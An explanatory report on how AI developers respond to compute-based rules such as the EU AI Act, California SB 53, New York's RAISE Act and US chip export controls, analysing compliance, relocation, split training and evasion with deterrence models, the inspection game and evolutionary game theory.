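# How AI developers respond to compute rules: complying, evading, relocating and splitting training across countries

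## What compute rules require and how a developer can respond

Compute is the processing power used to build and run an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2022, governments have regulated AI partly through compute. The European Union (EU), California and New York have passed laws that place extra duties on developers whose models took more than a stated amount of computation to train, and the United States controls the export of the most powerful AI chips. These are all compute rules, a term that covers any threshold, reporting duty, licence or export control based on chips or training compute.

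A developer facing such a rule can comply, train a smaller model, keep a product out of a country, move its work elsewhere, spread the work over several countries, or break the rule and hide the fact. Its response depends largely on the trigger, the fact that makes the rule apply. The trigger may be where a company sells a model, where it trains the model, who owns the company, or where its chips come from.

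### Measuring training compute

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer runs text through the model in short pieces called tokens, and software repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step on a chip.

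For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting steps. To make a prediction about one token, the chips perform about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and then only that fraction enters the formula.)

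Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, FLOP. That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. A model of this size would cross the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion training tokens and the two states' threshold after about 42 trillion.

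This total is different from the speed of a chip, though people often confuse the two. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; operations per second would then be the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Heim and Koessler (2024), relates the two for the Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. The model in the example would occupy 16,000 such chips for about twelve weeks at top speed, and for longer in practice, because chips do not run at top speed throughout.

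The formula covers only the main training run. The legal totals cover more, and in California and New York they include fine-tuning, the training that adapts a model after the main run.

### Why governments regulate through chips

Chips are physical goods, unlike datasets, algorithms and trained models, which are very easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating AI through chips on four properties. Outsiders can detect large training runs, because these need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. Suppliers can refuse to deliver chips. Officials can count chips and the operations they perform. A handful of firms dominate the key steps of production, including designing chips, fabricating them and making the lithography machines that print the circuits.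 Export controls depend mostly on the ability to refuse delivery and on the small number of suppliers, while a training threshold depends on counting.

Heim and Koessler also give practical arguments for compute thresholds. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold spares small firms and universities. Heim and Koessler also argue that a developer that uses less compute to avoid a threshold will generally end up with a less capable, and therefore less risky, model. If this is right, the regulator loses little when developers avoid the threshold this way.

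Heim and Koessler concede that a fixed threshold becomes easier to stay under as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. They therefore want regulators to use thresholds as a first filter to choose which models to examine. Tests of each model would then help regulators decide which safety measures it needs.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed compute rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. None had an independent technical means of checking whether a reported total was accurate or whether a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

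### The rules in late 2026

The first compute threshold in force anywhere was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023. It required companies to notify the US government of any model that would take more than 10^26 operations to train, report how they protected its parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). According to Ansari, reporting duties also applied to computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second with network links above 100 gigabits per second. A cluster running continuously at 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

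The four sets of rules below are the main ones that remain.

| Rule | Amount | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Trigger | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Placing the model on the EU market | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |
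| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report; report critical safety incidents; above $500 million in revenue, also publish and follow a risk framework | $1 million per violation | Training such a model, or starting to; no clause on place | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Much as in California; large developers must also file a disclosure statement | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Developing, deploying or operating the model even partly in New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
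| US chip export controls | No training amount; performance limits for chips | Obtain a licence before export | Criminal: $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. Civil: twice the value of the transaction, or a fixed sum above $300,000 if that is greater | Supplying a listed chip to a restricted destination or customer | In force |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may then argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if it judges that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

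In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the compute also cost more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, places fewer demands on developers, with effect from 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Alston & Bird. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations or starts a training run intended to exceed that amount. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

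Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties under SB 53. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Only these developers face the civil penalty. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of them, compared with the EU's 3%, although a developer could commit several violations.

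New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. They also define a large developer by revenue instead of compute, with the same $500 million threshold as California. The act still uses compute to determine which models it covers.

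The amended text from the New York State Senate is still strict in some respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, naming their main owners, and renew it every two years. The penalty for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day.

Export controls are a different kind of rule. The US Commerce Department issued the main ones in October 2022 and October 2023 to restrict China's access to advanced chips. They cover chips above set performance levels and computers that contain them, and Ansari notes that they also cover chipmaking equipment. Whoever supplies the goods must obtain a licence, so a developer abroad mostly experiences these rules as a shortage of chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the penalties.

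It is uncertain whether the two state laws will last. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Its goal is a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, and a clause in SB 53 makes the law give way wherever federal law preempts it.

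In 2026, Congress considered several proposals to override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports on the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which would set uniform national standards for audits, transparency and incident reports. A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws too, but Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that it would also create a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to stop unsafe models. Developers could therefore have more to comply with under a federal law than under the state laws it overrides.

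No federal standard had replaced the state laws by early December 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of rules to outlast the November midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a national standard. A developer planning a 2027 training run has to treat the California and New York rules as binding but possibly short-lived.

### Six responses

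*Compliance* means filing the notices, running the evaluations and publishing the documents that the rules require. *Staying below* means training with less compute than the threshold or, under a chip rule, using chips below the performance limit. *Withdrawal* means not offering a product in a country because of that country's rules.

The next two responses change where the work happens. *Relocation* means moving a company, its staff, its chips or its training to another country. *Split training* means training one model on chips at several sites, possibly in several countries. A developer may split a run for reasons unrelated to law, such as a lack of enough electricity at any single site. The split matters legally only where a rule applies to a single site or to what happens inside one country.

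*Evasion* means breaking a rule that applies and concealing the breach.

A large company can combine these responses, for example by complying in California, holding a product back from the EU and training in a third place where electricity is cheap.

### How the trigger narrows the choice

Suppose a developer in Canada trains the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model from the earlier example and wants to sell it in Europe. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, so the developer cannot avoid it by training in Canada or moving to Singapore. Splitting the run between the two countries would not work either, because the threshold applies to the model's total training compute. The developer's lawful options are to comply, train a smaller model or stay out of the European market.

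By contrast, a developer can avoid a rule tied to the training site by relocating. If a country requires a permit for every large training run on its territory but has no rule about sales, a developer could train across the border and sell the finished model in that country without a permit. Withdrawing from the market would be pointless, because the rule doesn't cover sales. Splitting the training across sites may also work if the permit depends on the amount of compute at each site. The weakness disappears only to the extent that other countries adopt the same rule, which is one reason some people propose international caps on training compute.

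The New York State Senate text covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a large developer would have to give up both its customers and its staff there to avoid coverage. A developer that moves its engineers to New Jersey remains covered as long as New Yorkers use the model, and one that blocks New York users remains covered if part of the development happens in the state. Because the text says "in part," splitting a training run across locations does not avoid coverage if some of the chips are in New York.

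SB 53's geographic reach is less clear. It applies to a person who has trained a model above the threshold, but does not specify where the training, the company or the customers must be. Courts would have to decide how far it reaches a developer with no presence in California, so relocating might not avoid it. The statute adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own, so a large company cannot reduce the revenue that counts by placing its model in a small subsidiary. It also counts the compute used for the developer's later modifications to a model, so splitting the work into an initial run and a long series of updates does not keep the total down.

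The export controls apply regardless of the size of the training run, since the supply of even one listed chip may need a licence. A Chinese developer cannot avoid them by withdrawing from the US market, because it still cannot lawfully obtain the chips without a licence. But the controls apply to the delivery of chips, so the developer can instead rent computing power from a data centre in another country. The United States moved to close part of this route, known as remote access, with a rule that took effect in November 2026. Governments can also change what triggers a rule, so a gap may not last as long as the data centre that a developer built to use it.

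### Avoidance and evasion

Staying below a threshold, withdrawing and, in most cases, relocating are forms of avoidance, in which the developer lawfully changes its conduct so that the rule does not apply. Suppose that the Canadian developer cuts its training data from 15 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. Its total falls to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. If it keeps honest records and later tuning does not push the total over the threshold, it has avoided the presumption of systemic risk. However, its model has learned from only about a quarter as much text, and the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

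Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and offers it to customers in New York in 2027. To avoid filing anything, it tells the state that the total was 9 × 10^25. This would be evasion, because the RAISE Act applies to the company and the false figure conceals the breach.

Evasion is a violation that the company conceals. A company that miscounts in good faith, or that openly refuses to comply and waits to be sued, breaks the rule but doesn't evade it. Writers on compute rules use these terms more loosely. When Heim and Koessler discuss how hard a threshold is to circumvent, they are considering a developer that lawfully reduces its training compute.

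Relocation and split training can be lawful or unlawful. A developer that builds a data centre abroad and fills it with properly licensed chips has relocated lawfully, even if it chose the country for its lack of AI law. If it obtained the chips by naming a false end user on the licence application, the chips have been diverted, meaning sent to a user or country that the licence does not allow. The two data centres may look identical from the outside, and Ansari points out that the export controls themselves provide no way to verify who uses a chip after its sale.

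## When compliance costs less than the alternatives

A developer choosing among these responses must consider what each one costs and how the government will react. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) treats the choice as a three-step game. First, a government decides whether to regulate a technology. Companies then comply, move the regulated activity to a country with lighter rules, or leave the market. Finally, the government decides whether to tolerate their response or extend its law to conduct abroad.

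Lancieri and colleagues call a company's move abroad "evasion" if the company still hopes to supply customers in the original country. Their definition covers more than concealed breaches of a rule, and much of what they describe is lawful relocation.

### Three steps and four outcomes

Governments usually start with rules about conduct on their own territory. They have police, agencies and staff there and can find violations cheaply, whereas enforcing a law abroad is expensive. The game can run through several rounds, but it ends in one of four ways in the regulating country:

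- **No regulation.** The government thinks the technology harmless, or expects that policing companies that move away would cost more than the rule is worth.
- **Compliance.** Companies adapt their products, because moving costs too much or because they expect the government to extend its law and catch them anyway.
- **A mixture.** Some companies comply and others successfully move. The government cannot stop them all and accepts that some products on its market do not follow its rules.
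- **Withdrawal.** Companies leave, because complying is too burdensome and moving is too expensive or unlikely to work.

A company's choice depends partly on whether it needs large physical assets in the country. A government can seize a factory or stop goods at the border, so a carmaker cannot easily ignore local rules. Digital services are easier to supply from a distance, and gambling sites have long served customers in countries that prohibit them. An AI developer resembles both, because its finished model is a file that can run almost anywhere, but training takes place in data centres, which are large, expensive and fixed in place.

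Google Books is an example of successful relocation. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright holder's consent. People in Europe could use the service too, but Google avoided liability in the EU because copyright law is territorial and the copying had happened elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues compare the scanning to training a model and the display of short extracts to deploying it. A rule that covers only training would similarly let a developer train a model abroad and deploy it in the country that made the rule.

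Governments can close such gaps. A US appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in European data centres. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which obliges US companies to hand over data under a warrant or subpoena wherever it is stored. Lancieri and colleagues think that companies move less often than one might expect, partly because they foresee such reactions. The EU acted in advance by writing the AI Act to cover providers abroad.

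Few governments apply most of their laws to conduct everywhere. If several do, companies face conflicting duties and may have to build a separate product for each market. Countries also compete for companies. Ireland attracted technology firms with low taxes and light regulation while other EU members bore some of the costs. In a summary of their article, Lancieri and colleagues describe President Trump's January 2025 order on AI as a possible invitation to shift operations to the United States. They expect AI rules to remain fragmented, with occasional cooperation among allies, because governments treat AI as a matter of national security. If they are right, developers will still find countries with lighter rules, but other countries' rules may also apply to them.

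### The deterrence condition

The game contains no numbers, so it cannot show when a company will prefer one response to another. To work that out, economists usually start from Gary Becker's theory of law-breaking. In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more benefit from it than from other uses of their time and resources. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of research on pollution rules, applies the idea to firms, which treat a fine like any other cost of doing business.

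Suppose that a developer would earn a profit V if the rule did not exist. If it complies, it keeps V − k, where k is the cost of complying. If it violates the rule and nobody finds out, it keeps all of V. If the authorities do find out, it pays a fine F and suffers other losses L, such as losing access to a market. With a detection probability p, and assuming that detection always leads to punishment, its average result from violating the rule is

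(1 − p) × V + p × (V − F − L) = V − p(F + L)

Complying leaves the developer better off when V − k is larger than this, which means when

k < p(F + L)

In a hypothetical example, a developer with a turnover of $30 billion would have to spend $20 million on evaluations, staff and paperwork to comply with a reporting rule. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, as in the EU, or $900 million. Complying is cheaper if the developer thinks its chance of being caught is more than about 2.2% ($20 million divided by $900 million).

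Now suppose that the authorities would also bar the developer from the market, at a cost of $3 billion in lost sales. The total loss rises to $3.9 billion and the required probability falls to 0.5%, or about one chance in 195. (This counts lost sales in full. The true loss is the profit on them, so the required probability would be somewhat higher.)

In this example, a fine of $1 million, New York's maximum for a first violation, is never enough by itself. Even a developer certain to be caught would save $19 million by paying it. A developer might still comply with such a law because it faces several fines at once or fears for its reputation. It might also be doing most of the work already. k includes only the extra cost of obeying this rule, so a developer that has prepared the same evaluations for the EU may need to spend very little more. If the extra cost is $500,000, a $1 million fine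 is enough once p exceeds 50%.

Because the condition multiplies p by the penalty, Becker concluded that a government can save resources by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. Inspectors and courts cost money, while a fine only transfers it. A high maximum fine lets the European Commission enforce the AI Act with few investigations, at least against large companies. For a start-up with little turnover, the maximum is €15 million, which at recent exchange rates is less than the $20 million cost in the example. The fine alone would not make compliance worthwhile, even if the start-up was certain to be caught.

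### Moving or splitting the work

Relocation has its own condition. Let M be the cost of moving and q the chance that the rule still applies afterwards, either because it already covered conduct abroad or because the government later extends it. A developer that moves pays M for certain and, with probability q, has to comply as well. Its expected cost is M + qk. This is less than k only if

M < (1 − q)k

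With k at $20 million and q at 50%, moving pays only if it costs less than $10 million. If the developer would have to spend the $20 million every year for five years, the limit rises to $50 million (ignoring interest), which is still far too little to pay for a new data centre large enough for frontier training. M is much lower for a company that was going to build abroad anyway, because it includes only the extra cost of choosing one country over another.

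The value of q can differ between duties in the same law. It is close to 1 for the AI Act's duties on systemic risk, because they depend on where the model is sold. The act also requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Lancieri and colleagues point out that it is unsettled whether that law covers training outside the EU. Copyright could therefore give a developer a reason to train abroad, even though the move would not change its other duties.

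Splitting a training run is also expensive compared with filing reports. If a run costs $500 million and splitting it across countries adds 10%, the developer pays an extra $50 million, compared with $20 million for complying. Even if splitting were certain to take the run outside the rule, it would save money only if it added less than 4% to the cost of the run.

### When the rule is a ban

These results depend on k being small. Suppose instead that a rule bans the model outright, that the developer cannot avoid the ban by relocating or leaving a market, and that giving up the model would cost it $5 billion. Breaking the ban with a split run would cost it the $50 million surcharge and, if it were caught, the $900 million fine and $3 billion in lost sales. The total is $3.95 billion, so even certain detection would not deter it. If the authorities had only a 50% chance of catching the developer,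 the fine and other losses would have to reach $9.9 billion to deter it, about a third of its turnover.

The calculation assumes that the developer keeps its $5 billion gain after the authorities discover the breach. If they discover the run early enough to stop it, the developer loses the gain and still pays the penalties, so it would have done better to obey. The timing of discovery therefore matters much more for a ban than for a reporting duty, where the developer saves only $20 million by staying silent.

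The example also leaves out the loss of chip supply. A developer that suppliers refuse to serve cannot easily train its next model, and the damage may last for years. Suppose this would cost it a further $10 billion. The total loss on detection would then be $13.9 billion, and the ban would deter the developer if p was above about 36%. Refusing to supply chips may be a more effective threat than any fine in current AI laws, although it works only on developers with no other source of chips.

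The condition also omits prison, which US export control law allows for individuals. Becker converts a prison sentence into money by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value they place on their lost freedom and consumption. A given sentence is therefore a larger monetary loss for someone with a high salary. But the condition includes only one decision-maker, and the person who goes to prison is not the company.

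### Who decides inside the company

People in a large company have different interests. An engineer whose bonus depends on finishing a model by June may care little about a fine that shareholders will pay two years later. Heyes notes that penalizing shareholders works only if they can influence the employees who make the relevant decisions. If they can't, a regulator may do better to punish those employees directly.

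Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) observe that when employees and executives jointly create a risk, it can be difficult to decide how to divide the liability between them. Hundreds of people may contribute to one training run, and the person who signs the report to the regulator may never have seen the compute logs. Segerson and Tietenberg also report that economists following Becker generally prefer fines to prison because prison costs society much more. Prison has one practical advantage over fines because a company cannot serve an executive's sentence, although it can compensate the executive afterwards.

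Firms also vary in honesty. Heyes cites evidence that some report truthfully even when lying would be more profitable, and that the character of top managers partly explains which firms do. These differences could have a large effect under rules that rely on self-reported compute. A compliance condition based on money alone would overestimate how often honest firms file false reports.

### Uncertain detection and contested fines

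A developer does not know p. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, treat imperfect knowledge of the probability and size of sanctions as a separate topic. Past compliance records are a poor guide, because agencies usually count a company as compliant until they prove otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the US General Accounting Office that only 3% of the pollution sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were. Compute rules have hardly any record yet, since the European Commission gained the power to impose fines only in August 2026.

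Uncertainty about p does not by itself change the decision. If the developer in the reporting example thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%, the average is 2.55% and the expected fine is about $23 million, so it complies. Its attitude to risk matters more. A company that dreads a $900 million loss will comply at a probability below 2.2%, while one that fears falling fatally behind its rivals may break the rules even at a higher one. Becker shows that raising p by a given percentage deters risk-takers more than raising the penalty by the same percentage, and that the reverse is true for people who dislike risk. Inspections would therefore be a better investment than larger fines if the developers most likely to break the rules are those risking the company on their next model.

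The developer can also influence p and F, which the condition treats as outside its control. Companies contest fines in court, for example. If the developer expects its lawyers to reduce the fine from the maximum of $900 million to $90 million, p has to exceed 22% to deter it. Heyes describes models in which higher fines lead firms to spend more on challenging them, sometimes so much more that violations increase.

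Firms can also make their operations harder to inspect. In another model that Heyes describes, more frequent inspections or larger penalties give firms more reason to do this, while more thorough inspections give them less. The model implies that regulators should inspect less often but more thoroughly. For a compute rule, this would favour a few close examinations of how a developer calculated its total over many quick checks of its paperwork.

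Once a firm has decided to break a rule, only the additional penalty for a larger violation restrains it. If exceeding a compute cap by 1% carries the same penalty as exceeding it tenfold, a developer that has exceeded the cap has no reason to stop. Similarly, a regulator that punishes an admitted breach as severely as a concealed one gives developers no incentive to come forward, so it may have to reduce the fine for admitted breaches to keep developers reporting them.

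### Repeated dealings

The deterrence condition describes a single decision, but a frontier developer deals with the same regulators each time it releases a model. Repeated dealings may explain why most US firms complied with pollution rules most of the time, even though penalties were so rare and small that the deterrence condition implies hardly any would. In Connecticut, according to figures that Heyes quotes, officials knew of 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases. The average penalty was $221, or less than $6 per known violation.

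In Harrington's explanation, which Heyes sets out, the regulator sorts firms by their inspection record. A firm that passed its last inspection is in good standing, and the regulator forgives its next violation but moves the firm to a watch list. A firm on the list faces the maximum penalty if inspectors catch it again, and returns to good standing if it passes. Because complying lets a listed firm avoid the penalty and regain lenient treatment, it may comply some of the time even if the maximum penalty is smaller than the cost of compliance. A $1 million fine could therefore produce more compliance under this system than the single-decision example suggests.

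A regulator that enforces several rules against one company can also bargain. Suppose two rules each cost $15 million to obey and each carry a maximum penalty of $10 million. If the regulator enforces them separately, the company will break both, because each penalty is cheaper than complying. But if the regulator offers to overlook one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the company can either spend $15 million to comply with one rule or pay $20 million in penalties for breaking both. It will then comply with one rule instead of neither.

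*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* uses game theory to find the conditions under which cooperation between regulators and firms lasts, even though firms could gain in the short term by breaking the rules. A developer that plans to be in business for many years has more to lose from a regulator's distrust than one that needs a single successful model to survive. Repeated dealings therefore make established companies more likely to comply than a comparison of short-term costs would suggest.

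### The inspection game

The political scientist Tsebelis makes a more basic objection to Becker's approach in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989). Tsebelis argues that one cannot treat the chance of being caught like the chance of rain, because police patrol more when more people break the law, while rain does not depend on who carries an umbrella. Tsebelis calls this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

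In this view, the proper model is a game between the offender and the enforcer. The table applies such a game to the reporting example, with the $900 million fine and no lost sales. It assumes that an inspection costs the regulator $2 million and always reveals a violation, and that catching a violation is worth $40 million to the regulator. All these figures are invented. Each cell gives the developer's result and then the regulator's, in millions of dollars.

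| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer violates | −900, +38 | 0, 0 |
| Developer complies | −20, −2 | −20, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the developer always complies, the regulator saves money by not inspecting. The developer then stops complying, the regulator resumes inspections, and the developer complies again. In the only equilibrium, a situation where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, both sides choose at random. Each sets its odds so that the other has no reason to prefer either option.

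The developer is indifferent when the inspection rate times $900 million equals $20 million, which gives a rate of 2.2%. This is the same figure as in the deterrence condition, but it is now a result of the game rather than something the developer takes as given. The regulator is indifferent when the violation rate times $40 million equals $2 million, which gives a rate of 5%.

Doubling the fine to $1.8 billion halves the inspection rate, to 1.1%, but leaves the violation rate at 5%, because the violation rate depends only on the regulator's costs and benefits. The higher fine reduces violations at first, but the regulator then finds fewer of them and cuts back on inspections, and violations return to their old level. Making compliance cheaper has the same result. Violations stay lower only if the regulator's incentives change. If an inspection cost $1 million instead of $2 million, the violation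 rate would fall to 2.5%.

In *The Effect of Fines on Regulated Industries*, Tsebelis (1991) criticizes economists who had concluded that higher fines make firms comply more. He argues that they took a firm's risk of being caught as given, when they should have derived it from the agency's aims.

### Replies to Tsebelis

*Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1992) shows that the result fails if the policy-maker moves first. In the example, a regulator that committed itself to inspecting slightly more than 2.2% of the time would stop all violations, and a higher fine would let it do this with fewer inspections. Tsebelis had considered a similar case and answered that the enforcer would want to cut back on inspections once violations stopped. But that matters only if the enforcer is free to cut back, and a law can prevent this by requiring audits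 on a fixed schedule.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also show that, even when both sides move at once, the result holds only for discrete policies and sufficiently small changes in payoffs. A large change can turn one kind of game into another. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the developer in the example violates the rule whether or not anyone inspects. Raising the maximum to $900 million cuts its violation rate from 100% to 5%, and only increases beyond that leave the rate unchanged. Tsebelis likewise concedes, in discussing economic sanctions, that a country will always misbehave if the penalty is smaller than the benefit. The inspection game is therefore no argument against raising a fine that is lower than the cost of compliance.

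Others have questioned the set-up. In an exchange between Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), Bianco argued for a repeated game and Ordeshook for one with more than two players, while Tsebelis defended the original. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the payoffs from empirical studies and found that more severe punishment may affect offending after all. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population, to argue that the paradox disappears when the population is finite. This is relevant to compute rules because there are very few frontier AI developers.

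The evidence on ordinary crime is mixed. Tsebelis noted that research had shown that more frequent enforcement reduces crime but had not shown that harsher penalties do, and he took this as indirect support for the game. Becker's theory can also explain this pattern if offenders like risk, because such offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size. Becker also cited studies of seven serious crimes in which both the probability and the severity of punishment reduced offending. Such evidence cannot distinguish between the two theories, and none of it concerns companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

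For compute rules, the most useful lesson of the dispute is about the regulator's budget. Inspections are rare in the game because the regulator prefers to save the money when it expects compliance. There are so few frontier developers that a legislature could fund an inspection of every covered model. At the invented price of $2 million each, inspecting thirty models a year would cost $60 million, a fifteenth of the maximum fine in the example. Making the inspections reveal anything would be harder, given the lack of independent checks that Ansari found.

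## Models with many developers, users and regulators

The deterrence condition describes one developer deciding alone, and the inspection game adds only a regulator. In practice, whether a developer benefits from breaking a rule can depend on how many other companies are breaking it.

Suppose ten developers can each save $20 million by ignoring a reporting rule, and the fine is $100 million. The regulator can tell which companies are probably breaking the rule, but it has enough staff to investigate only one a year. If a developer would be the only one breaking the rule, it would certainly be fined, so it complies. If the other nine are already breaking the rule, the tenth faces only a 10% chance of an investigation and an expected fine of $10 million, so it breaks the rule too. Breaking the rule becomes profitable once five others are doing it.

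Full compliance and universal violation are both stable here under the same rule, fine and budget. Predicting which will occur requires knowing how the industry behaved at the start and how companies react to each other.

Competition can also change how much a company loses by complying with a rule. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model, co-developed by Bueno de Mesquita, of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). The firms believe that being first is enormously valuable, and strong competition can make the race riskier. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make companies release too early or too late. They release too early if the first to release gains an advantage, especially if their technologies are similar. But a company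 may also wait so that it can learn from its rivals' experiments. A rule that delays every release by a month would therefore do much more harm to a company in a race than to one that was already planning to wait.

### Strategies that spread by copying

Evolutionary game theory began in biology, where strategies that produce more offspring become more common. In models of regulation, strategies spread because people and companies copy others who earn more. These people and companies do not need to be fully rational or to know everyone's payoffs.

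Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, apply this idea to three populations: users, developers and regulators. In each game, one randomly chosen member of each population makes a decision. The user either trusts and adopts an AI system or does without it. The developer either complies with the safety rules, at an extra cost, or violates them. The regulator either pays for enforcement or saves the money.

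From time to time, a member of a population compares its average payoff with that of another member and may switch to the other's strategy. The probability of switching is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × D))

where D is how much more the other member earns and β measures how strongly payoffs influence decisions. If β is zero, switching is a coin toss. Alalawi and colleagues set β at 0.1 in their simulations, so a developer copies a rival that earns one unit more about 52.5% of the time. Better strategies therefore spread slowly, with many mistakes along the way. Members also switch at random now and then, which lets a strategy return after it has died out.

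The table shows the payoffs in the simulations where enforcement is a small burden on the regulator. Adoption is worth 4 units to each side. Complying lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and being punished for a violation lowers it by 1.5. Enforcement lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it has to punish someone. The letter ε stands for the value of an unsafe system to the user as a fraction of the value of a safe one, and is negative if the unsafe system does more harm than good.

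| User | Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts | Complies | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Adopts | Complies | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Adopts | Violates | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Adopts | Violates | Does not enforce | 4ε | 4 | 4 |
| Does not adopt | Either | Either | 0 | −0.5 if it complies, otherwise 0 | −0.5 if it enforces, otherwise 0 |

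A violation leads to punishment only if the user adopts the system and the regulator enforces the rules. Let x be the share of users who adopt, z the share of regulators who enforce, u the punishment and c the cost of complying. Compliance spreads among developers when

u × x × z > c

This is the deterrence condition from the single-developer case, with x × z in place of the detection probability. For the numbers in the table, x × z must exceed one third, so if 80% of users adopt, compliance spreads only when more than about 42% of regulators enforce.

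But the regulators stop enforcing, because enforcement always lowers their payoff by at least 0.5 and brings them no benefit. Those who stop do better, and others copy them. As z falls towards zero, no punishment is large enough to keep developers compliant. Users end up adopting unsafe AI if it is still of some use to them (ε above zero), and adopt nothing if it is harmful. As in Tsebelis's inspection game, a higher fine has no lasting effect unless the regulator's own incentives change.

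### Rewarding regulators or publishing their records

Alalawi and colleagues test two remedies. In the first, the government rewards regulators for catching violators. If every user adopts and the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5, regulators do better by enforcing the rules when more than a third of developers are violating them. Developers do better by complying when more than a third of regulators are enforcing. This can produce a cycle in which violations rise, regulators start to enforce, developers comply, and regulators stop because no violators are left to catch.

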